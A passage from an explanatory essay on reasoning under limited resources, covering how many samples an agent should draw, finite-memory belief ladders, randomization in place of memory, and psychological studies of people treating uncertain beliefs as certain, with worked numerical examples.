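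| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Seconds per decision | Correct answers per minute | Correct minus wrong answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 2.2 | **18.2** | 9.1 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.6 | 16.2 | **9.2** |
| 5 | 71.4% | 3.0 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 74.1% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, one sample is best. Let s be the time a sample takes as a fraction of the time an action takes. One sample earns more than three if

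(2/3) / (1 + s) > 0.7 / (1 + 3s),

which is true when s is above 1/39, or about 2.6%. If s is above 1/3, the agent should guess without taking any samples. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, blind guessing earns nothing, and one sample beats three if s is above 1/9. (Vul and colleagues put these last two limits at 1/2 and 1/10, but their formula gives 1/3 and 1/9.)

The result doesn't depend on fixing the number of samples in advance. Vul and colleagues also let the agent stop sampling as soon as one option was far enough ahead, as the agent in the tiger problem does before opening a door. The best of these stopping rules used about as many samples on average as the best fixed number. With up to 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of sampling times, but the best number rose as high as 75 when samples took very little time.

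For decisions on a continuous scale, such as where to aim a throw, the best number of samples depends on the difficulty. Careful aim helps when the target is a trash can across the room, but it is wasted when the can is an inch below the hand, or when it is at the foot of the Empire State Building and the thrower is at the top.

### Do people decide this way?

Vul and colleagues wanted to explain why people's judgments can be close to optimal in aggregate but not individually. When psychologists ask many people how long a cake will bake in total, given that it has been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer is close to the best estimate. But individual answers vary roughly as much as real baking times do, as if each person had recalled one cake or a few. In an experiment on learning categories, the average answers matched those of an ideal learner that weighs every possible rule, but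 individuals seemed to pick one or two rules and apply them throughout.

Choices can look random for reasons other than sampling. In the economic model in *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (2025), agents recall only a small part of their experience, and their choices stay random however much experience they gain. A person who has baked only three cakes would also answer questions about baking differently from other people, without sampling anything. Vul and colleagues think sampling explains more of the variation, partly because two guesses by the same person differ more when more time passes between them.

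If people do sample, they should take more samples when a decision matters more, provided the time each sample takes has a fixed value. If that time is worth one cent, the agent should take one sample when a correct answer is worth 10 cents, three when it is worth $1, and 49 when it is worth $100. In the calculation above, raising the stakes doesn't change the best number of samples, because if every answer in the series is worth ten times as much, so is every second.

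Vul and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 published studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off. If one option pays off 70% of the time, someone who decides from one sample chooses it in 70% of trials. Someone who samples until one option leads by two chooses it in 84% of trials. The researchers could therefore estimate from people's choices how many samples they took. The estimates were higher in studies with higher stakes, with a correlation of 0.61 between stakes and number of samples (both on logarithmic scales). The studies also differed in other ways, and the estimates assume that people were sampling.

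### A sample is not the mode

An agent with one sample and a mode-only agent both act on a single possibility. In the problem with two routes, an agent that already had the mode would do better than one with a sample. Both mistakes carry the same penalty, so the likelier route is the best choice, and it is right 75% of the time. Sampling is useful to an agent that doesn't have the mode stored and would have to work it out, so its success doesn't justify storing only the mode.

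To draw the tunnel 70% of the time, the agent needs a source that produces the tunnel 70% of the time. That source encodes the probability even if the agent can't read it off, whereas a stored mode doesn't encode it.

This matters on the stranded climber's two roofs, where the mode-only record is "safe" for both. A climber who imagines one descent, and calls for help if it ends in a fall, will climb the dangerous roof 60% of the time and the easy roof 99%. The average loss is 0.18 on the dangerous roof and 0.0009 on the easy one, compared with 0.3 and 0 for the mode-only agent. If the climber imagines three descents and calls for help when any ends in a fall, the average loss on the dangerous roof drops to about 0.065.

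An agent that takes only a few samples is likely to overlook rare disasters. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. A player who imagines a single outcome will miss the bullet five times out of six, and one who imagines three will miss it 58% of the time. They suggest that an agent could deliberately oversample the outcomes with the highest stakes, which might also explain why vivid disasters come to mind so easily.

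Oversampling gives the right average only if the agent corrects for it. The climber with the explosives has a 1% chance of a fall with a utility of −49. If this climber imagines a fall half the time, each imagined fall should count for 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of its utility, or −0.98, and each safe landing for 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 times its utility of 1. The average is then 0.5, which is correct, and a few draws will usually include a fall. But the climber has to know the 1% to make this correction, so a source that only produces outcomes at the right rate is not enough.

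Davis makes a more basic objection in *Rational representations of uncertainty*: an unbiased, independent sample often takes as much computation as the exact answer. If it does, the agent should calculate the exact answer and be right 75% of the time instead of 66.7%. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one such sample may be slow and involve a lot of ordinary calculation. Their model shows how many samples an agent should take if it samples, but not that sampling is better than the alternatives.

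### Five levels of confidence

An agent with limited memory may receive far more evidence than it can keep. Halpern and colleagues model such an agent as a finite automaton with only a few internal states. It moves between these states according to fixed rules, and its current state is everything it remembers.

The world in their example is either good or bad, and in each round it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. The agent can play safe, for a payoff of 0, or take a risk, which pays 1 when the world is good and −1 when it is bad. It never sees its payoffs. After a risky move it sees one of four signals, with these probabilities:

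| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good world | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bad world | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

After a safe move it sees nothing, so an agent that always plays safe would never find out that the world had improved.

The agent's states are ordered from lowest to highest. In the lowest state it plays safe, but each round it has a small chance of moving up to try the risky move again. In every other state it makes the risky move. Signal 1 moves it up one state, unless it is already in the highest, and signal 4 moves it down. It ignores the other two signals because they are weaker evidence.

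An agent that always knew the state of the world would earn 0.5 per round on average, since the world is good half the time. An agent that always took the risk would average 0. In Halpern and colleagues' simulations, agents with two memory states earned more than 0.15 per round, and agents with five earned more than 0.4.

The two-rung agent is close to a mode-only agent, since it remembers only its current guess, "good" or "bad". In a good world, a misleading signal 4 arrives in 10% of risky rounds, and each one sends the agent back to playing safe. In a bad world, signal 4 takes 2.5 rounds to arrive on average. The best chance of stepping up from the bottom turns out to be about 0.2 per round. The agent then takes the risk in two-thirds of good rounds and one-third of bad ones, and earns

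0.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17.

With five memory states, the upper four all represent the guess "good", with increasing confidence. One misleading signal now moves the agent from the top state to the next one down, where it still takes the risk. If the world stayed the same for long enough, the agent would take the risk in about 94% of good rounds and 6% of bad ones, for an average payoff of 0.44. It loses a little of that after each change in the world.

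So the agent more than doubles its earnings by remembering roughly how sure it is. This takes only two more bits of memory, since two states take one bit and five take three, whereas an exact belief state would need a probability stored to many decimal places. The rungs aren't probabilities, but the agent can use them, like the lead in the tiger problem, to judge how far to trust its guess.

Adding rungs eventually stops helping, because a confident agent is slow to change its mind. When the world turns bad, the agent moves down by an average of 0.3 rungs per round, so it takes about 13 rounds to get from the top of a five-rung ladder to the bottom, and about 133 if there are 40 rungs above the bottom one. It loses 1 in each of those rounds. Halpern and colleagues prove that longer ladders can bring earnings as close as one likes to the maximum of 0.5, provided the world changes rarely enough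 for the length of the ladder. The chance of stepping up needs little retuning for longer ladders, since earnings changed little when the agent kept the chance that was best for five rungs.

### When the world never changes

The best ladder is different if the state of the world is fixed and the agent makes one decision at the end. Halpern and colleagues describe earlier work on this case by the economist Andrea Wilson. Her optimal agent also reacts only to the strongest signals, but it rarely leaves the top or bottom rung. A short run of misleading signals is therefore unlikely to overturn a conclusion that took a lot of evidence to reach.

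Two agents of this kind can see the same evidence and end up disagreeing. For example, two jurors might have five levels of belief, from 0 (convinced that the defendant is innocent) to 4 (convinced of guilt). One starts at level 1 and the other at level 2. The first evidence suggests innocence, and they move down to levels 0 and 1. The rest suggests guilt, and the juror at level 1 climbs to level 4, while the juror at level 0 is stuck there.

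With unlimited memory, the jurors could count all the evidence, so its order would make no difference. With only five levels, even the best available design is affected by the order. Psychologists usually describe this kind of polarization as a bias, but Halpern and colleagues argue that it may result from making good use of a small memory. Their argument shows that a rational agent could behave this way, but not that this is why people do.

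### Random choice in place of memory

Wilson's agent moves between some levels only with a certain probability, and the ladder agent steps up from the bottom at random. This is odd because the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the expected utilities of the options, so it can't be higher than that of the best option. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, finds two good reasons for an agent to randomize anyway. It may have run out of time to think when the best option it has found involves chance, or it may have too little memory to carry out a better plan.

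The second reason applies even to an agent whose designer has unlimited time. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. An agent that can be in only two states has to keep guessing which coin it is. If it can't randomize, the best it can do is guess "99%" until the first tails and "90%" forever after. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips and 57% after 200. By 500 flips it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails by then.

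If the agent returns from "90%" to "99%" with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees heads, it is right about 77% of the time, however long the flips go on. A run of 30 heads is good evidence for the 99% coin, but an agent with two states can't count to 30. Switching with a 1 in 30 chance at each heads roughly replaces counting, because the agent then switches after 30 heads on average.

Icard's other example is a driver who will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. There is a 10% chance of a police officer at each, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car, so each stop costs more than the last.

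| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Stop at every sign | 28.1 |
| Skip every sign | 71 |

The best plan requires the driver to remember how many signs they have skipped. A driver who can't remember must treat every sign alike and does worse, but can make up most of the difference by skipping signs at random.

Pigeons seem to do something similar. In one experiment that Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got food for keeping all short sequences of pecks equally common. When only single pecks counted, they learned to alternate. When pairs counted, they learned to peck left twice and then right twice. For triples, the shortest solution is a repeating pattern of eight pecks. None of the pigeons learned it. Nearly all ended up pecking in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from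 coin tosses, and random pecking also makes all triples equally common in the long run.

Randomness can replace a missing counter, but how much randomness works best depends on the probabilities. The 0.03 in the coin example comes from a formula that contains both coins' chances of heads, so the designer has to know them even though the agent doesn't.

### Choosing what to store and how to use it

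The examples so far concern the best version of a given method or a given form of memory. Davis argues that an agent should choose its representation and its method together, because each affects the resources the other needs.

In Davis's example, an observer watches a shopper take a few steps and predicts the next one. The observer could store a table of how likely each next step is after every possible path. Or the observer could store the shopper's preferences, work out which items the shopper is probably after, and predict the next step from that. The second representation allows at least two methods. The observer can go through every combination of items, or can simulate random shoppers until one takes the same steps as the real one and use that simulated shopper's next step as the prediction.

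Suppose the shopper wants ten items, with four possibilities for each, and has taken five steps. There are 4^10, or about a million, possible combinations of items. Simulating one shopper takes 16 random choices, ten for the items and six for the steps. The number of simulations needed depends on how unusual the observed path is.

| Representation and method | Operations if the path is 1 in 1,000 | Operations if the path is 1 in 1,000,000 |
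|---|---|---|
| Table of paths, look up the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Preferences, every combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Preferences, one random sample | 16,000 | 16,000,000 |

Sampling is the faster way to use the preferences when the shopper does something ordinary, and going through every combination is faster when the behavior is strange. The table of paths is fastest in both cases, but if each step can go in four directions, it needs 1,024 rows for five steps and more than a million for ten. It is also useless in any other store, whereas knowing that the shopper likes hamburgers can help in a grocery store or at an airport.

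Davis writes the value of a representation r as

EU(r) = Σ P(t) × max U(a, r, t) − M(r) − L(r).

The sum runs over the tasks t the agent may face, and "max" picks the method a that has the highest value on each task after subtracting a penalty for computation. M(r) is the penalty for keeping the representation in memory, and L(r) is the penalty for learning it. An agent that will face one narrow task many times may do best with a bare table, but a richer representation can be worth learning and storing if the agent has many different tasks, because a single set of stored probabilities serves them all.

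Approximating doesn't always make a rich representation practical to use. Davis cites a 2011 result by Johan Kwisthout and others that, for many common problems of inference, finding even an approximate answer of fixed accuracy is intractable in general, meaning that the computation grows exponentially or worse as the problem gets larger. The agent may therefore have to simplify the problem itself, for instance by treating some connected events as independent.

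Davis mentions one type of large problem that is tractable when there are few hidden variables and one explanation is much more probable than the others. The most likely explanation is then easier to find and more often right, although the alternatives could still matter if the stakes are high.

The same regress arises here, because finding the representation with the highest value means searching an enormous number of possibilities, and Davis points out that this search is itself intractable. The agent also can't list all the tasks it will face. Davis suggests, based on recent work on how people learn concepts, that agents keep representations that have been useful before and change them slightly for new tasks. They may never find the best representation, but they don't have to start from nothing each time.

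## Treating a belief as certain: outright belief in human reasoning

Suppose the walker with the umbrella is 70% sure that a storm will arrive overnight. If it does, the probability of rain on the walk is 0.8, and if it doesn't, the probability is 0.2. The overall probability of rain is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A walker who treats the storm as certain gets 0.8 instead, and this error can change the decision. Suppose the utilities are 2 for getting wet, 4 for staying dry with the umbrella and 8 for staying dry with free hands. Leaving the umbrella at home is really worth 4.28, which is better than the 4 for taking it. But a walker who puts the probability of rain at 0.8 values leaving it at 3.2, and so takes it. (An agent that drew a single sample, like the driver in the previous section, would assume the storm only 70% of the time.)

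In general, an agent that treats A as certain gets the probability of rain wrong by

P(not A) × [P(rain | A) − P(rain | not A)],

which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 here. If the walker were 99% sure of the storm, the error would be only 0.006. Treating a claim as certain therefore does little harm when the agent is nearly sure of it, but people also do it when they are far from sure.

### Reasoning from the best guess

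Psychologists were studying this shortcut by the early 1970s. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, examined it in multistage reasoning, where the conclusion of one stage is the starting point for the next. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave a task of this kind to 22 US Army image interpreters. They read reports from sources of known reliability, then said which of two hypotheses was more likely and gave the odds. To answer correctly, they had to consider both whether the reported event had happened and what it would imply if it had.

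Suppose the event has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, and the source is right 70% of the time. If the hypotheses were equally likely at first, the report should change the odds to

(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 1.9 to 1.

Someone who treats the report as certain would say 9 to 1. The interpreters seem to have judged the event as if it had happened and then multiplied by the source's reliability, which would give 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 to 1. That is still much too high, because even if the event were conclusive, this source could justify odds of only 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 to 1. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) states the general principle that confidence in a conclusion can't exceed confidence in the weakest step. The interpreters' odds were generally too cautious, but with the least reliable sources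 they were generally too high.

In 1994, Murphy and Ross found a similar pattern in how people use categories. Participants saw drawings by several children. Five of the drawings were triangles, and Bob had drawn three of them. When asked about a new triangle, nearly everyone said that Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60% confidence. They then predicted its color from Bob's drawings alone, as if nobody else could have drawn it.

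The early evidence for this came from experiments in which changing the less likely category had no visible effect, but those experiments could have missed a small effect. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, therefore introduced a way to tell from a single answer whether a person had used one category or several. In an example from Murphy, Chen and Ross's *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four squares. A new square is more likely to be striped if Federico certainly drew it, but more likely to be black if both children's drawings count. People put the probability that Federico drew it at about 65%, yet only 30% of their answers took both children into account. Of 47 participants, 22 consistently used one child's drawings and 7 consistently used both children's.

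In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) found the same thing when people reasoned about causes. In one of their stories, a lake has lost two kinds of animal. Either one species of snail or two other species together could explain both losses. Participants learned whether each cause "occasionally" or "usually" leads to bacterial growth, then estimated the probability of bacteria in the lake. In later versions, they learned the probability of each cause. The table shows the participants' average estimates, in percent.

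| What participants did or learned | "Occasionally" for both causes | "Usually" for the likelier cause only | "Usually" for the less likely cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better explanation | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Rated the probability of both explanations | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Learned that the causes had probabilities of about 65% and 35% | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| Also learned that "occasionally" meant 20% and "usually" 80% | 34 | 65 | 48 |

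In the first three rows, information about the less likely cause did not raise participants' estimates. Participants in the second row had just rated the two causes at 66% and 34%. Information about the likelier cause raised their estimates by 10 points, so information about the other should have raised them by about 5, but their estimates fell by 1 point.

In the last row, the correct answers are about 20, 59 and 41. The participants' estimates were all too high, but they took the less likely cause into account. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people given all the numbers may treat the question as a math problem instead of relying on their intuitive beliefs. In *Belief digitization*, the same researchers (Johnson, Merchant and Keil) later reported eight studies in which people again treated uncertain information as simply true or false.

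Someone whose answer matches one possibility may still have considered the other. The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* describes experiments by Konovalova and Le Mens in which a quantity had two plausible values, 75 and 55. People reported one or the other and nothing in between, but a rational model explained their answers better than two rival models did. Someone who considers both values may still have good reason not to answer 65, just as nobody would expect the boiler repair to take exactly its mean time. This explanation doesn't work for the snails, because those participants had to estimate a probability, which should combine both causes.

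### What brings the alternatives back

Asking people for the probability of every possibility can lead them to take more than one into account. In one experiment, people gave a probability for every child instead of naming the most likely one and rating only that child. The proportion of answers that took both children into account rose to 87%. When Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with randomly assigned groups, the proportion was 34% with the usual questions and 69% with the new ones. Both groups were about equally sure of the most likely child, so the difference came from how people used their uncertainty.

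From several experiments, Murphy and colleagues concluded that people do better when both categories are in working memory as they make the prediction, whether or not they understand why both matter. This may explain why rating both explanations didn't help with the snails, since those participants gave their ratings on one page and made their prediction on the next.

Ross and Murphy, in *Category-based predictions*, found that people still used only one category when the story emphasized the uncertainty. A threatening possibility is more effective at getting people to consider a second category. Zhu and Murphy (2013), in *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, had 31 students read stories such as one about a man whose sore throat is probably a minor infection. The doctor adds that it might be a cold in one version and throat cancer in the other. The students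 then estimated the chances that the man would have a fever and that he would need surgery.

Across the stories, mentioning a dangerous alternative raised predictions consistent with it by an average of 10.4 percentage points. Mentioning a harmless alternative raised matching predictions by only 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. But danger can also distort people's beliefs. When the dangerous category was the most likely one, some people denied that it was.

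People may also be more careful when they have to act. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, asked which of two career books a professor should bring to a meeting with a student whose major she has forgotten.

| | Science major (65%) | Business major (35%) | Overall chance that the book is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's book | 65% | 3% | 43% |
| Jones's book | 41% | 78% | 54% |

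A professor who assumes that the student is a science major brings Smith's book, which lowers the chance of being useful by 11 percentage points. In stories like this, people tended to consider both categories. But they also did so when one category was at least 90% likely and they would have done better to consider only that one. Changing how the facts were presented made people use both categories more often, whether or not the second one mattered. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's use of a second category doesn't come from understanding when it is relevant.

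High stakes may also fail to make people consider less likely possibilities. In Johnson and Hill's *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, people predicting asset prices still relied on the most likely possibility alone.

### Why set uncertainty aside?

Several philosophers argue that treating some claims as certain is a sensible way to think with a limited mind. They distinguish credence, which is a degree of confidence such as 99%, from outright belief, which is simply taking a claim to be true.

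Gilbert Harman argued in the 1986 book *Change in View* that people can't use probabilities for all their reasoning. To be ready for any combination of ten possible pieces of evidence, a person would need about a thousand probabilities, and for 20 pieces, about a million. The same growth gave the robot with 50 propositions more than a quadrillion possible worlds. Harman's argument makes it hard to see how anyone could use probabilities for everything. But designers can slow the growth by using the fact that many propositions are irrelevant to one another, so the argument doesn't rule out using probabilities for a few important questions.

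Outright beliefs can make reasoning much simpler. Suppose a plan depends on ten yes-or-no claims. The agent would have to consider 1,024 combinations of true and false, but if it takes nine of the claims to be true, only two are left. If each of the nine has a probability of at least 99%, the chance that any of them is false is at most 9%. So any probability the agent calculates by assuming all nine is wrong by at most nine percentage points, and usually by much less.

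This defense doesn't excuse what people did in the experiments. Treating a 65% credence as certain can produce an error as large as 35 points, and considering a second child's drawings takes little effort.

Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, in a 2014 article on belief and credence, describe an outright belief as a default disposition to treat a claim as true in reasoning. Someone who believes that the pharmacy closes at eight will usually plan the evening around that time without considering any other, but will phone to check if a child urgently needs medicine. On this account, the person can believe throughout that the pharmacy closes at eight, and stops relying on that belief only when a mistake would do more harm.

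A mode-only agent can't make this switch, because it has stored no information about how likely the pharmacy is to close earlier. An agent with outright beliefs sets its uncertainty aside but can recover it, either from a stored credence or by going back to the evidence. Dervish, the office robot, similarly planned from its most likely position but kept a list of the other possible positions.

The people in the experiments could report a confidence of 65%, and could use it when asked the right question, so they were not mode-only agents in this sense either. But they had the drawings or the story in front of them, so the experiments don't show how much of the uncertainty they would have kept in memory.

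### A hundred beliefs

Suppose someone has a hundred independent beliefs, each with a probability of 99%. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it is already below one half with 69 beliefs. A person who treats each of the hundred as certain, and accepts whatever follows from them together, will be certain of something that is probably false.

The beliefs can even contradict one another. With 459 of them, the probability that at least one is false exceeds 99%. If the agent believes everything that is at least 99% likely, it must believe each of the 459 claims and also that they aren't all true.

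One reply is to limit how many uncertain beliefs an agent can use in a single argument. If each belief has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that any of five is false is at most 5%, whether or not they are independent. An agent that wants to be 95% sure of a conclusion can take five such beliefs for granted, but for an argument that needs more, it must return to its credences or check some of the steps. The agent only has to count its assumptions, which is easy as long as it remembers which earlier conclusions also rested on assumptions.

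Another reply is that some inconsistency is acceptable because a person can't find all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The check takes so long because there are 2^140, or about 1.4 × 10^42, ways for the beliefs to be true or false together. The encyclopedia attributes the time to the number of pairs of beliefs, but there are only 9,730 pairs, and beliefs that are consistent in every pair can still be inconsistent as a set, as the 459 claims show.

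People have inconsistent beliefs because consistency is hard to check, but that doesn't make the beliefs safe to rely on. An agent that knows its beliefs are probably not all true should avoid plans that fail if any one of them is false.

### Knowing when to reconsider

In a 2019 article, *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Julia Staffel examined how an agent would move between certainty and uncertainty. If the walker starts treating the storm as certain, they have to raise the probability of rain from 0.62 to 0.8 to stay consistent, and change the probability of everything else that depends on the storm. When the walker stops treating the storm as certain, they have to restore all the original probabilities. Making these changes could take as much work as reasoning with the original probabilities, and the belief was supposed to save that work.

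Staffel concludes that people don't manage their beliefs this way, and that the simpler methods available to them can leave their attitudes inconsistent. A walker might lower the probability of the storm back to 0.7 but forget to change the probability of rain. Staffel also argues that if outright beliefs exist to simplify reasoning, any ideal rules for keeping them consistent must be simple enough for people to follow.

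A further objection is that an agent can't know when to stop treating a claim as certain unless it has kept some trace of its uncertainty. This is right, but the trace can be very small. If the agent believes outright only what is at least 99% likely, one number covers all its beliefs, because each has at most a 1% chance of being false. Let L be the loss if a belief turns out to be false, and c the loss from stopping to reconsider. If

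0.01 × L < c,

reconsidering can't be worth it, and the agent doesn't need to look up the credence for that particular belief.

Suppose a climber faces 1,000 easy roofs, each with a 99% chance of a safe descent, and carries explosives on ten of them. Calling for help has a disutility of 0.1, and a fall is 50 times as bad with the explosives. The climber should therefore call for help on those ten roofs and climb down the rest. Suppose also that weighing the risks on one roof has a disutility of 0.02.

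| Policy | Total loss over 1,000 roofs |
|---|---|
| Always treat the descent as safe | 4.0 |
| Weigh up the risks every time | 20.0 |
| Weigh up the risks only with explosives | 0.2 |

Always treating the descent as safe loses 0.4 on each of the ten roofs. Weighing the risks every time avoids this loss but loses more in effort. The third policy is best as long as checking for explosives loses less than 0.0038 per roof.

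The climber can use the single number to decide when to reconsider, but it may not be enough to decide what to do next. With the explosives, the climber should call if the chance of a safe descent is 99% and climb if it is 99.9%. A climber who knows only that the chance is at least 99% has to find the exact figure, inspect the roof again or play safe by calling.

Surprise can be another cheap trigger. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a shop is open, then arrives to find the lights off. The lights are off 2% of the time when the shop is open and 90% of the time when it is closed. The probability that it is open falls to

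0.99 × 0.02 / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.69.

The person can notice the surprise just by knowing that an open shop rarely has its lights off. They can leave the possibility that the shop is closed out of their reasoning until something unlikely happens. A person who had really set the probability to 1 would still be certain that the shop was open.

Both triggers can fail. A surprise can't correct a belief that keeps the agent from testing it, as the note about API X did. And the agent can't notice that the stakes are high unless it has some idea of what will happen if the belief is false. The students who read about the sore throat considered cancer when the doctor mentioned it. Someone who had stored only "throat infection" might never have thought of cancer, and so would have seen nothing at stake. An agent can guard against this without storing a probability, by attaching a warning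 such as "possibly cancer" to the belief.

### Is the Bayesian ideal the right standard?

In these arguments, probabilities are the ideal and outright beliefs are a compromise, but some critics question that ideal. A Bayesian agent has a probability for every claim it considers and updates these probabilities whenever it gets new evidence. *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal* (Dantas, 2023) compares such an agent with one that holds only outright beliefs, can withdraw them, and can leave a question open.

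Both agents explored a simulated cave with hidden pits and a monster. A breeze indicates a nearby pit and a stench indicates that the monster is close, but some breezes and stenches are false alarms. The agents had to find gold and escape, and also form accurate beliefs about where the dangers were. In one of the conditions, the agent with outright beliefs scored higher than the Bayesian on the measure of accuracy that Dantas favors,

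α = (t − f) / (t + f + 0.01),

where t is the total amount of truth in the agent's beliefs and f the total amount of falsehood.

The choice of measure matters here. Suppose ten claims are all true. Under the simplest of Dantas's scoring rules, a Bayesian agent that gives each claim a probability of 0.7 has t = 7 and f = 3. Another agent believes four and leaves the other six open, so it has t = 4 and f = 0. The Bayesian's α is 0.40 and the other agent's is almost 1. Dantas also used a measure that divides t − f by the total number of claims, which would give both agents 0.4.

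An agent can therefore raise its α score by leaving questions open. This may be a good standard for someone who wants to avoid believing falsehoods, but a person who has to enter one of two rooms must compare them even without an outright belief about either. Dantas's simulations test some assumptions of the Bayesian position, including the assumption that a rational agent needs a degree of belief in every claim it considers, but Dantas does not claim to refute that position.

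The broader dispute is whether a standard nobody can meet should guide anyone. Defenders of such standards compare them to physics models without friction, which describe impossible situations but still show how force and acceleration are related. On this view, people can try to come as close to the ideal as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections. The first is that an agent with no limits might be so unlike any known thinker that nobody can say how it would reason. The second is that many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final, whereas physicists later add friction back into their models.

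Icard holds that a standard of rationality should identify the best way for an agent to proceed given its limits, which may be to treat most of its beliefs as certain. But someone still has to judge which way is best, and Icard notes that the usual method is to average the results over what might happen. The climber with 1,000 roofs can follow the simple rule about explosives without calculating anything, but the comparison that favors this rule depends on the 1% risk of a fall.
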